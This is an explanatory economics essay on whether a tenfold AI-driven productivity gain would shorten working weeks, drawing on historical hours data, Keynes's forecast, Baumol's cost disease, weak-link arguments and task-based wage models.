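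Most of the gap in working hours between rich and poor countries comes from the share of adults who work. In the poorest third of countries, 75 percent of adults had jobs, compared with about 54 percent in the richest. People with jobs worked 38.4 hours a week in the poorest countries, 41.1 in middle-income countries and 35.0 in the richest. The difference is largest among people aged 55 and over, who worked 21.8 hours a week in poor countries and 7.6 in rich ones. Adults in rich countries also seem to do less housework, about 18 hours a week compared with 25 in poor countries, though Bick and colleagues call that evidence only suggestive because the surveys cover different chores.

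Andreescu and colleagues get almost the same slope from historical data. They built series for 57 countries and regions from 1800 to 2025, during which the world's output per hour rose about 24-fold and hours per worker fell from about 3,200 a year to 2,100. Their central estimate is that hours fall by 0.15 percent for each 1 percent rise in productivity. They also write that people took 35 to 40 percent of the gain as leisure. That figure is larger because it measures how far output per head fell short of what it would have been with unchanged hours, while ν is the share in logarithms, which is 0.15.

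The response has weakened, though. Using only the years since 1980, Andreescu and colleagues estimate a figure of 0.08 for hours per worker, which means a tenfold gain would cut a 40-hour week to about 33 hours. The Financial Times' *Are we about to enter an age of leisure?* also notes that working hours have fallen more slowly in many developed countries in recent decades.

### Did people choose shorter hours?

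If working hours fell because people became richer and wanted more free time, another large productivity gain should shorten them again, but it might not if hours fell for another reason.

Taxes are a rival explanation for shorter hours in richer countries, which tax wages more heavily and pay more to people who don't work. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, built a model with both taxes and income effects and fitted it to data on taxes, government transfers and hours. They found that income effects are the main reason hours fall as countries get richer.

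Three years later the same economists gave a fuller answer in *Structural Change in Labor Supply and Cross-Country Differences in Hours Worked* (2022). In poor countries, most people work for themselves, often on small farms, and can work a few hours whenever it is worthwhile. As an economy modernises, more work moves into wage jobs, which require searching and commuting, so some people stop working altogether. In the poorer half of the world, this shift to wage work explains as much of the fall in hours as the income effect does. In the richer half, the income effect is stronger, and taxes and transfers also start to matter.

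However, the fixed costs of holding a job fall as countries develop, which tends to raise working hours. Commutes get shorter, workplaces get safer, and more recently people have been able to work from home. When Bick and colleagues projected these trends, the falling costs almost cancelled the forces reducing hours, and average hours stayed roughly constant for the next sixty years. Hours still fall eventually in their model, because the cost of getting to work can't go below zero.

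Andreescu and colleagues object to treating hours as something workers choose. They argue that employers want long hours, and that workers got shorter ones by organising, striking and voting. They point out that most of the fall in hours came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were strongest. Hours rose in the early Industrial Revolution, when workers had little power and wages were stagnant. They therefore call their elasticity of 0.15 "political".

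The timing fits their account, but some of their other evidence is ambiguous. Self-employed people's hours have moved in the same direction as employees' hours. Andreescu and colleagues take this as a sign that social norms matter, but it also fits the simpler view that people who can set their own hours work less when they get richer. Bick and colleagues found no link between a country's income and its legal limits on daily hours or weekly working days. Such laws may well matter for differences between countries of similar income, but they don't seem to explain why people in rich countries generally work less than people in poor ones. Most plausibly, higher incomes made people want more time off, while organisation and law affected how soon they got it.

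### What lottery winners and cash trials can add

Studies of windfalls avoid some of these problems, because chance decides who gets the money. The Swedish and American studies of lottery wins and cash payments found that people earned 4 to 50 cents less for each extra dollar they received.

The results could differ this much for several reasons besides the three-year limit on the American cash payments. A 60-year-old lottery winner has far fewer working years left in which to cut back than a 20-year-old. Taxes and the ease of moving to part-time work also differ between countries.

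Because a prize doesn't change the hourly wage, these studies measure only the income effect, and they should show larger cuts in work than the historical record does for the same increase in income. Most of the gains since 1870 reached workers as higher wages, which is one reason working hours halved while consumption multiplied.

Lottery studies also can't measure two effects of a whole country getting richer. Employers can change the normal work week for everyone, and a day off is worth more when other people have it off too. A lottery win changes only one household, so the winner still has the same employer and standard shift, and their friends are still at work on Friday.

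### Why the fifteen-hour week did not arrive

Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year. Econlib reports that American full-time workers averaged 42 hours a week in 2024, down from 47 in 1930. The average for all workers is 34.2, but that includes part-timers, so it isn't comparable with the 1930 figure.

The period Keynes was living through may have misled him. In Maddison's figures, American hours per worker fell by 28 percent between 1913 and 1950, while output per hour rose two and a half times. That corresponds to a ν of about 0.37, within the range that Keynes's forecast needed. Between 1950 and 1998 output per hour rose by slightly more, but hours fell by only 14 percent, a ν of about 0.15. Extending the earlier pace would have produced a forecast roughly like Keynes's. But the earlier period included the Depression and two world wars, so its pace may not be good evidence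 of what workers wanted.

Some of the leisure that Keynes predicted has come as longer retirement. Crafts estimates that a British man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. His expected hours outside paid work and sleep over his adult life rose by 58 percent. Crafts calculates that Keynes might have predicted a lifetime rise of 53 percent, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that 1930s demographers forecast. On this measure, people got more free time than Keynes would have expected.

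That result reflects longer lives more than shorter hours. Men's longer lives account for 8.8 of the 11.7 extra years of retirement. Much of the extra time also went to housework, and leisure alone rose by 42 percent, compared with the 56 percent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. Expected lifetime hours of paid work fell by a quarter, from about 106,000 to 79,000. Under Keynes's version, they would have fallen to about 35,000.

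Still, the working week looks much shorter when averaged over the whole of adult life. From age 20 to death, Crafts's figures come to about 43 hours a week for the man of 1931 and 26 for the man of 2011. *The Figure*, from the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse, similarly gives a lifetime average of about 20 hours a week for a 20-year-old university student today and more than 40 for someone born in 1930. Education also delays the start of work. Andreescu and colleagues find that until the 1960s and 1970s, men aged 15 to 24 were almost as likely to work as other men of working age, and that in most regions fewer than half of them now do.

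Crafts adds that saving for retirement can keep the working week long. A man reaching 65 in 2011 could expect to live 18.3 more years, against 11.4 in 1931, so he needed about 1.6 times the savings to maintain the same standard of living. People who want a comfortable twenty-year retirement have a reason to keep working full time in their forties and fifties.

Another common explanation is that people found new things to buy. The economic historian Jan de Vries has argued that households around the time of the Industrial Revolution worked longer because more kinds of consumer goods had become available. Andreescu and colleagues doubt this because wages were stagnant and the average height of English workers was falling, which doesn't suggest that people were working more in order to live better. The explanation is more plausible for the twentieth century, but cars, televisions and foreign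 holidays arrived while hours were falling, so at most they slowed the fall.

Comparison with others works in a similar way. A worker who cuts her hours falls behind neighbours who don't. Andreescu and colleagues note that she might be happy to work less if everyone did, which would make shorter hours hard for individuals to choose but easier for a country to agree on. This explanation is hard to test with national averages, because hours fell by half in countries where people presumably compared themselves with their neighbours all along.

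Recreational goods have become cheaper and more varied, which makes time off more enjoyable and should have made working hours fall faster, so this change doesn't help explain the gap. It may be part of why hours fell at all, and Crafts cites the economist Dora Costa's view that it made retirement much more attractive.

The best-off also show little sign of having become satisfied and cut back on work, as Keynes hoped people would. In 1974, highly educated British men did less paid work than men with little education, 320 minutes a day against 356. By 2014 they did more, 332 minutes against 318. Bick and colleagues find that better-paid workers work shorter hours in most countries, but that in the richest countries hours are flat or rise with the wage.

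Keynes was right that richer people would want more time off, but he overestimated how much more by a factor of about two. This seems to explain most of the gap.

### What happened when the gain came quickly

Most of these gains came at 1 to 3 percent a year, so the historical record is mainly of slow change. Japan is the best example of a rapid gain. Its output per hour rose 10.8 times between 1950 and 1998, about the same gain that took Britain 128 years. Hours per worker fell by 19 percent, but hours per head of population fell by only 2 percent, from 925 a year to 905. The Japanese took almost the whole gain as output, which rose more than tenfold per head.

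The cut in hours also came late. By 1973, Japanese output per hour was already 5.6 times its 1950 level, yet hours per worker had fallen by only 6 percent and hours per head had risen. Over the next 25 years productivity only doubled, but hours per worker fell by 14 percent. People may need time to get used to being rich, or the Japanese may have worked long hours to rebuild a country that the war had left short of machines and buildings.

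Not all other countries fit that pattern. Between 1950 and 1973, German output per hour rose 3.7 times and hours per worker fell by 22 percent, no slower than in the long-run record. In Spain, output per hour rose 4.2 times and hours barely changed.

Even Japan's gain took almost half a century, long enough for one generation to retire and another to start work with different expectations. Slow gains also gave employers time to shorten the standard week a few hours at a time, and much of the adjustment came from young people starting work later and old people stopping earlier. If productivity rose tenfold within five or ten years, most workers would still have contracts, mortgages and pension plans from before the gain. The historical record doesn't show how quickly people in mid-career would cut their hours after such a fast gain, or whether their wages would have caught up by then.

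In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen says AI will probably increase total leisure, but he asks how long that will take and says AI has so far made him busier. A worker whose hourly pay suddenly rises a lot, and who doesn't know how long that will last, has good reason to work more now and take time off later.

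## What if only some work becomes ten times as productive?

Technology has never sped up all work equally. A haircut still takes about as long as it did in 1810. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen reports that output per hour in American cotton mills rose more than eight hundredfold between 1810 and 2011, while national output per head rose thirtyfold.

The worker whose pay went from $20 to $200 an hour at unchanged shop prices would pay ten times as much for a haircut if barbers also came to earn $200 an hour but took as long as before. Her real wage would rise tenfold only if nearly everything she buys took a tenth as much labour to produce as before.

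### From one task to a whole economy

People who say that AI makes them ten times as productive are often talking about one task. Suppose a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 28 deciding what to build, testing it and talking to customers. If AI makes writing the code ten times as fast, those 12 hours shrink to 1.2 and the whole job takes 29.2 hours, which makes the programmer 37 percent more productive. Even if writing the code took no time, the gain would be only 43 percent.

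When an industry becomes ten times as productive, its goods get cheaper and people buy more of them. The industry's working hours may then fall by much less than nine-tenths, or even rise. The whole economy becomes ten times as productive only if the gain covers nearly everything people buy.

### Why haircuts get dearer

In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol explained why pay rises even in work that doesn't become more productive. The economist Luis Garicano retells Baumol's most famous example in his Silicon Continent essay *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* A string quartet needs the same four musicians for the same time as it did 200 years ago, so its productivity hasn't risen. But musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's, because other employers would otherwise have hired them away. Garicano adds that a hairdresser in 2024 earned far more than one in 1950, mainly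 because productivity rose elsewhere.

Suppose a shirt and a haircut each take an hour of work. At a wage of $20 an hour, each costs $20. Automation then lets a worker make ten shirts an hour. If the wage stays at $20, a shirt now costs $2 and a haircut still costs $20. A haircut now costs as much as ten shirts instead of one, even though the barber's work hasn't changed.

When some goods get cheaper to make, goods that still need the same labour become relatively more expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. It is less harmful than the name suggests. A haircut still costs an hour's pay, but people who buy one have more money left over because their shirts are much cheaper.

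Some buyers do find it harder to pay. A reader of Silicon Continent commented that the loser is the person paying for the quartet, not the violinist. European governments have a similar problem, because they employ about a fifth of all workers, including teachers and police officers, whose productivity has barely grown for decades. Garicano expects AI to make this worse, forcing governments to raise taxes, cut services or borrow more.

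If shirtmakers become ten times as productive, the number who have to find other work, such as barbering, depends on how many more shirts people want. If people want only a few more, most shirtmakers have to change jobs.

### A model with two goods

The elasticity of substitution, η (eta), measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. If η is below 1, buyers switch so little that they spend a larger share of their money on the good that has become relatively more expensive. If η is above 1, they switch enough to spend a larger share on the good that has become relatively cheaper.

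Suppose that people spend half their income on shirts and half on haircuts, and that making either takes only labour. Workers can do either job and earn the same wage, and competition keeps prices equal to labour costs. Shirtmaking then becomes ten times as productive. If the wage in dollars stays fixed, the price of shirts falls to a tenth and the price of haircuts stays where it was. With the standard utility function in which η is constant, the real wage rises by a factor of

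[0.5 × 10^(η−1) + 0.5]^(1/(η−1))

and the share of workers making shirts becomes

10^(η−1) / (10^(η−1) + 1)

The first formula is undefined when η is exactly 1, but its result approaches the square root of 10, about 3.2, as η approaches 1.

| η | Real wage | Workers making the automated good (50 percent before) | Week that would keep the old standard of living | Week if ν is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
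| Near 0 | 1.8 times | 9 percent | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 24 percent | 17 hours | 34 hours |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 50 percent | 13 hours | 32 hours |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 91 percent | 7 hours | 28 hours |

To see what happens in each row, imagine 100 workers who start out making 50 shirts and giving 50 haircuts an hour, and suppose for now that they don't change their hours.

With η near 0, people want shirts and haircuts in fixed proportions. Extra shirts are no use to them without extra haircuts, so about 41 of the 50 shirtmakers become barbers. The nine who remain make 91 shirts an hour, and the 91 barbers give 91 haircuts. Everyone gets 1.8 times as much of both as before, even though each barber still gives only one haircut an hour.

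If η is 0.5, people buy many more shirts, but far fewer than ten times as many. About 24 workers make 240 shirts, and 76 barbers give 76 haircuts. Shirts are now cheap and account for only about a quarter of spending.

When η is 1, people always spend half their income on each good. Shirts cost a tenth as much, so people buy ten times as many, and nobody has to change jobs. The 50 shirtmakers make 500 shirts, and the number of haircuts doesn't change.

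When η is 2, people treat the cheap good as a decent replacement for the expensive one. It is hard to imagine shirts replacing haircuts, but recorded music did replace live performance for many listeners. About 91 workers make the automated good, and its output rises eighteenfold, while output of the other good falls by more than four-fifths.

The real wage would rise by nearly the full factor of ten only if η were very large, meaning that people hardly cared which of the two goods they had. Otherwise the gain would be smaller, because people want something that hasn't become easier to make. People content with their old standard of living would still have to work 7 to 22 hours a week, compared with four if all work had sped up. With the ν of 0.2 from the long-run trends, people would work 28 to 35 hours instead of 25.

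### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen studied what happened to jobs in three American industries that automated heavily. He used the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which people buy more of a good when its price falls by 1 percent. If each 1 percent gain in productivity cuts the price by 1 percent, the percentage change in the industry's employment is the elasticity minus 1. Employment therefore rises by half a percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by half a percent if it is 0.5. The dividing line is 1, as it is for η in the two-good model.

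His estimates, which he describes as very rough, fall from well above that line to almost nothing:

| | Early price elasticity | Late price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' use of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Bessen explains in *Automation and jobs* that the average adult in the early 1800s had one set of clothing. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth no longer led them to buy much more. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses,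 especially from the 1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

Bessen's explanation is that people put a good to its most valuable uses first. While cloth is expensive, they buy it only for clothes, and a lower price brings in many new buyers and uses. Once it is cheap enough for curtains and upholstery, a further price cut adds few new uses. He shows that under several common assumptions about how the values of those uses are distributed, employment in an industry first rises and then falls as productivity grows.

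In the nineteenth century, workers moved from farms to cotton mills even though productivity was growing faster in the mills, at 3 percent a year compared with 2.3 to 2.6 percent in growing corn, oats and wheat. This doesn't fit the simplest reading of Baumol, in which workers steadily leave the work that is improving fastest.

The arithmetic behind the four-hour week is almost exactly right for a mature industry. At an elasticity of 0.02, a tenfold gain in productivity would leave cotton mills needing about a tenth of the labour. But instead of working four hours a week, most weavers would lose their jobs and look for work in industries whose products people still wanted more of.

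Bessen's evidence implies that AI's effect on jobs in an industry depends on how much unmet demand the industry has. Software for searching legal documents became a booming market, and the number of paralegals rose. The speed of automation affects how quickly jobs appear or vanish, but not which of the two happens. Bessen limits this forecast to ten or twenty years, because demand for today's expanding services may eventually be met too. The forecast also fails if machines replace workers completely, since demand for the product then creates no demand for labour. Complete replacement had been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator was the only one whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation.

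### How much light do people want?

Garicano uses lighting to argue that demand has limits. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and economic growth* (2025), he reasons that for lighting to keep its share of the economy, people would have to use 40,000 times as much light as in 1800, to match the gain in productivity. He guesses that they use perhaps 100 times as much.

That guess is far too low. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* puts British use of light per person in 2000 at 6,500 times its 1800 level. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* gives a smaller but still nearly 2,000-fold rise between 1800 and 2010.

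Garicano's conclusion may still be right. Fouquet and Pearson find that by 2000 light cost less than a three-thousandth of what it had in 1800. Each person used 6,500 times as much, so spending per person roughly doubled. Income per person rose fifteenfold, so light's share of income fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. But Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites a calculation by a researcher named Tsao that the world has spent about 0.72 percent of its income on light for 300 years, which suggests the share didn't fall at all.

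In either case, when light became cheap, people lit every room, and then streets, shops and factories, rather than keeping one candle and working a little less. But they used nowhere near enough light for it to take over their budgets. Kling doubts that one product is a good guide to a technology like AI, which could affect many industries. He points out that productivity has grown faster than demand in food and manufactured goods, but more slowly than demand in health care and education. He thinks AI's long-run effect depends on whether it can make productivity grow faster than demand in those two sectors as well, and he would bet on this taking at least two or three decades.

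### Weak links

A weak link is a task that has not become more productive and so limits the output that depends on it. For example, a restaurant with the world's best chef still gives its guests a bad evening if the waiter is rude. Garicano traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 named his theory after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this to AI. He notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth, but that the large gains will be slow to arrive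 because machines first have to take over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the same conclusion from his essay.

In the two-good model, if a second breakthrough made shirts another ten times as easy to make, the real wage at η near 0 would rise from 1.8 to 1.98 times its original level. If shirts cost nothing, it would reach its limit of 2, because all workers would then be cutting hair. At η of 0.5, the limit is 4. Whenever η is below 1, progress in only one half of the economy cannot raise the real wage past a fixed limit.

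The limit is much lower when only a small part of the economy becomes more productive. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises a talk by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, who calculate that infinitely productive software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer. Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so if people still need everything else in the same proportions, making software free saves them only that 2 percent.

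It matters a great deal, then, how much of the economy a tenfold gain covers:

| Part of spending that becomes ten times as productive | Real wage, η near 0 | Real wage, η of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 75 percent | 3.1 times | 4.2 times |
| 90 percent | 5.3 times | 6.8 times |
| 99 percent | 9.2 times | 9.6 times |

With η near 0, leaving out a tenth of the economy costs workers almost half of the possible gain.

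Economic growth statistics can also understate the gains. Coey (2025) discusses a case in which the output of computer code grows very quickly but its price falls even faster. Code then becomes a negligible share of spending and adds almost nothing to measured growth, even though people may be far better off.

In a preliminary paper on past US growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They conclude that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

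AI research is moving in this direction. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Company leaders have reasons to present their progress favorably. Scientists who use AI also still do part of the work themselves, and that part can limit the overall gain.

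### What if machines take over the weak links too?

Jones's argument depends on people continuing to do some important tasks, but AI companies are trying to automate those as well. In the shirt and haircut economy, suppose robots later make barbers ten times as productive. At η near 0, this multiplies the real wage by another 5.5, whereas the same productivity gain in shirts multiplied it by only 1.8. At η of 0.5, the haircut gain multiplies the wage by 4.3 and the shirt gain by 2.3. Automating the weak links therefore raises wages more when the economy depends more heavily on them, so an economy could see little benefit from AI for years and then a great deal in a short time.

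Garicano expects something like this in individual professions. He told the research group Epoch AI that as long as AI makes mistakes and needs a person to check its work, that person's time limits output. A lawyer with an AI assistant is only a somewhat better lawyer. Once the AI can handle a case alone, output can jump. He thinks that just before a major change in one profession, people might conclude that nothing is happening.

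People who expect fast growth often accept that weak links hold back the economy but think those links will be automated sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, notes that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes a much more cautious result from Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Results this far apart from a single model show how much the forecast depends on the assumed speed of automation. We can't settle that speed from two centuries of history, because no earlier machine could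 learn a new task as generally as today's AI systems can.

Legal rules may preserve some weak links even if machines are good enough to replace them. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models beat radiologists on some tests of reading scans. Yet *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) reports that radiologists' pay and the demand for them are at record highs. Garicano attributes this partly to the variety of real cases and partly to legal liability, which keeps a person responsible for each one. European rules require human pilots on the flight deck, and the aviation regulator has halted moves towards single-pilot flights. Garicano also expects lawyers' and doctors' associations to lobby for laws that preserve their role.

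If the links do disappear, the two-good model is no longer a good guide, because it assumes that workers make everything and receive everything they make. A machine that cuts hair without a barber breaks that assumption. Total output could then rise tenfold without a tenfold rise in wages.

### What would still be scarce?

Some things would stay scarce even if machines could do every job. Garicano argues that to understand an economy after AI, we should ask what remains scarce, because whoever owns or provides it gets paid. In his model, the scarce thing could be computing power, worthwhile problems for the AI to solve, or human time, if each job still needs a person to approve or carry out part of it.

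Land is the clearest case, because moving workers out of shirt-making can produce more haircuts but not more seafront. If everyone's income triples and people keep spending the same share of it on land, land prices triple and each household ends up with the same plot. If one worker alone took her gain as free time and kept her old income, she could afford only a third of her old plot. Each person therefore has a reason to keep working that would disappear if everyone cut back together.

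Status, the object of Keynes's relative needs, is similarly limited. Only a tenth of people can live in the most desirable tenth of homes, however productive the builders are.

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas argues that human involvement will become the scarce resource that matters most for jobs. He expects work to move to what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer pays for. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craft, which he says already employ nearly 50 million Americans. His opening example is Starbucks, which could have automated more of its coffee-making but decided that it had cut staff too far and is hiring more baristas.

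In the two-good model, workers change jobs only because relative prices change. Imas relies on the fact that people also buy different things as they get richer, even at the same prices. Imas cites the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to this income effect, and only about a quarter to prices. Bessen thinks prices mattered much more for particular goods, such as cloth. Both may be right, since a fall in the price of cloth can draw workers into mills while higher incomes draw people from industry as a whole into services.

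If rich people want more human attention, their demand would keep working hours up. An hour of a therapist's attention takes an hour of the therapist's time, so no machine can make therapists ten times as productive without replacing them.

Imas's own experiments support part of this argument. Participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some randomly chosen people would be unable to get it. In another experiment, where people bid on art prints, being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to the value of an AI-made one. These results suggest that people value human-made things partly because others can't have them. They don't show that people feel the same about nursing or child care, where exclusivity matters little.

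Imas also notes that in 2022, the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He doesn't claim that workers' share of national income will rise, and he expects land, energy and computing power to absorb a lot of income too.

The economist Philip Trammell objected in the comments on the essay that today's rich are a poor guide to a richer future. Rich people have probably spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, he wrote, yet people are now hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on performers. He argues that this is because inventors kept coming up with new things to buy. If AI speeds up invention, it could create many new machine-made products that draw spending away from human services. Imas replies in the essay that artisans declined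 when most families were too poor to pay extra for handmade things, and that the decline may reverse once the machine-made version costs almost nothing.

It is also unclear whether people prefer human care. When Garicano suggested that nobody would want a robot carer, his fellow economist Joshua Gans replied that he would much rather be washed by a robot than by a person.

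## Would wages rise as fast as output?

Imagine an island where ten bakers bake 100 loaves an hour by hand, and each earns ten loaves an hour. Someone then installs ovens that bake 900 loaves an hour without help. The island now gets 1,000 loaves from ten hours of work, so its labour productivity has risen tenfold. But an eleventh baker would still add only ten loaves an hour, and no employer would pay more than that. The wage stays at ten loaves, and the owners of the ovens get the other 900.

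Suppose the machines were instead tools that let each baker bake 100 loaves an hour. An eleventh baker with the tools would add 100 loaves an hour, so employers would compete for bakers until the hourly wage was close to 100 loaves, less the cost of the tools. Output and hours would be the same as in the first case, but the bakers would be up to ten times better off.

Where employers compete, the wage follows what one more hour of work adds to output. Labour productivity is an average, which also counts loaves that no baker touched. The labour share connects the two:

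real wage = labour share × labour productivity

By definition, the average hourly wage equals output per hour times the labour share (the fraction of output paid to workers), as long as wages and output are measured with the same prices. A tenfold rise in productivity therefore raises the wage tenfold only if the labour share stays the same. The shirtmakers and barbers in the two-good model received everything the economy produced, so their labour share was always 100 percent. With the self-running ovens, the bakers' share falls from 100 percent to 10 percent, so their wage doesn't rise at all.

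### Three effects of automation on pay

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which lowers the labour share (the displacement effect). If the machine does the task more cheaply, the economy produces more, which raises demand for people in the tasks they still do (the productivity effect). Over time, firms create new tasks that people do better than machines, which raises the labour share (the reinstatement effect).

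Suppose production consists of eight tasks, and each receives an eighth of all spending regardless of its cost. People do four of the tasks, so the labour share is 50 percent. Output per hour of work is $40, and the hourly wage is $20. Machines then take over two of the four tasks, and output rises tenfold.

| | Tasks people do | Labour share | Output per hour | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 of 8 | 50 percent | $40 | $20 |
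| Displacement effect alone | 2 of 8 | 25 percent | $40 | $10 |
| With the productivity effect | 2 of 8 | 25 percent | $400 | $100 |
| With two new tasks for people | 4 of 10 | 40 percent | $400 | $160 |

Before any new tasks appear, output has risen tenfold and the labour share has halved, so the wage rises fivefold. The machine owners' income per hour of labour rises fifteenfold, from $20 to $300. A worker could keep the old standard of living by working eight hours a week, rather than the four that would be enough if wages had risen tenfold. With the ν of 0.2 from the long-run trends, the worker would choose to work about 29 hours a week.

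The wage rises in this example only because output more than doubles, which is what it takes to make up for workers losing half their tasks. If the machines were only slightly cheaper than the people they replaced, and output rose by half, the wage would fall to $15. A modest gain from automation can therefore be worse for workers than a huge one.

New tasks may not always protect wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs are combinations of steps people already performed. Writing prompts for AI systems is a recent occupation, for example, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the result and trying again, all of which people did before. If machines can do all the small steps, they can also do any new job that combines them.

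### Automation against capital accumulation

Korinek and Suh model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which machines can do every task. Tasks in the model differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks also depend on one another, so a shortage of any one limits total output.

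The numbers below come from a simple version of the model with nine machines per worker, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, and machines that do as much as a worker at any task they can do. Output and wages are relative to an economy with no automation, where the machines stand idle.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100 percent |
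| 50 percent | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90 percent |
| 70 percent | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62 percent |
| 80 percent | 9 | 3.2 | 36 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 | 1 | 10 percent |
| All | 10 | 1 | 10 percent |

Output rises tenfold, while the wage more than quadruples and then falls back to where it started. At first, automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that limit output, which makes their work more valuable. Later, so many people crowd into the few remaining tasks that human work is no longer scarce. Once 90 percent of tasks are automated, each task gets the same amount of work whether people or machines do it, and from then on one more worker adds exactly as much to output as one more machine.

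This assumes that the number of machines stays fixed. But automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, which raises wages as long as some tasks still need people. With 18 machines per worker instead of nine, the wage in the 90 percent row would be 3.3 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. At full automation, however, extra machines no longer make human work more valuable, so the wage in the bottom row is 1 however many machines there are.

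Whether wages keep rising or collapse thus depends on whether some tasks stay out of machines' reach. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, and wages and output both rise for ever at about the pace of the past century. In the second and third, machines can do everything within 20 years and within five, respectively. Output then grows up to ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks and leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, recover once the country has built enough machines, and then rise in line with output.

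Society could also reserve some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic" jobs and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the country would give up a growing share of its potential output.

### Wages set by the price of computing

The wage at full automation is easier to understand in the model from Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work by computer-controlled machines. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

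Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. Growing food, producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. The arts, hospitality, design and academic economics may be supplementary.

He proves that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If people and computers specialised instead, as two trading countries do, the tasks left to people would grow no faster than the population and would hold back total output as everything else kept growing. An efficient economy would therefore use some of its compute on those tasks. People and computers then add to output separately, like the bakers and the self-running ovens.

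Suppose one unit of compute can replace an hour of work and produces $30 of output. Then an hour of work is also worth $30, because it saves a unit of compute. With 100 hours of work and 100 units of compute, output is $6,000 and workers get half. If compute grows to 9,900 units and hours stay the same, output rises to $300,000 and workers get 1 percent, though they still earn $30 an hour.

Wages don't fall to zero, because the compute that could replace a worker has other uses. But they don't keep growing with output either, even in supplementary work. If musicians' pay rose above the cost of the compute that could replace them, for example, firms would switch to computers.

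Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power to show how small the labour share could get. A human brain may perform between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10^28. Computers might eventually perform 10^54, which would make the labour share practically zero. But the 2023 estimate he cites for the world's computers is only 10^21. Even at the lowest estimate for the brain, all human brains together were then about 8,000 times as powerful. In his formula, the labour share stays well above half until computers catch up.

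Still, Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. He imagines sending 1 percent of workers, after AGI, to a zone where they produce everything the old way. They would make 1 percent of the old output, and the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their post-AGI wages. If they could make more in the zone than they earn outside it, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output. Post-AGI wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

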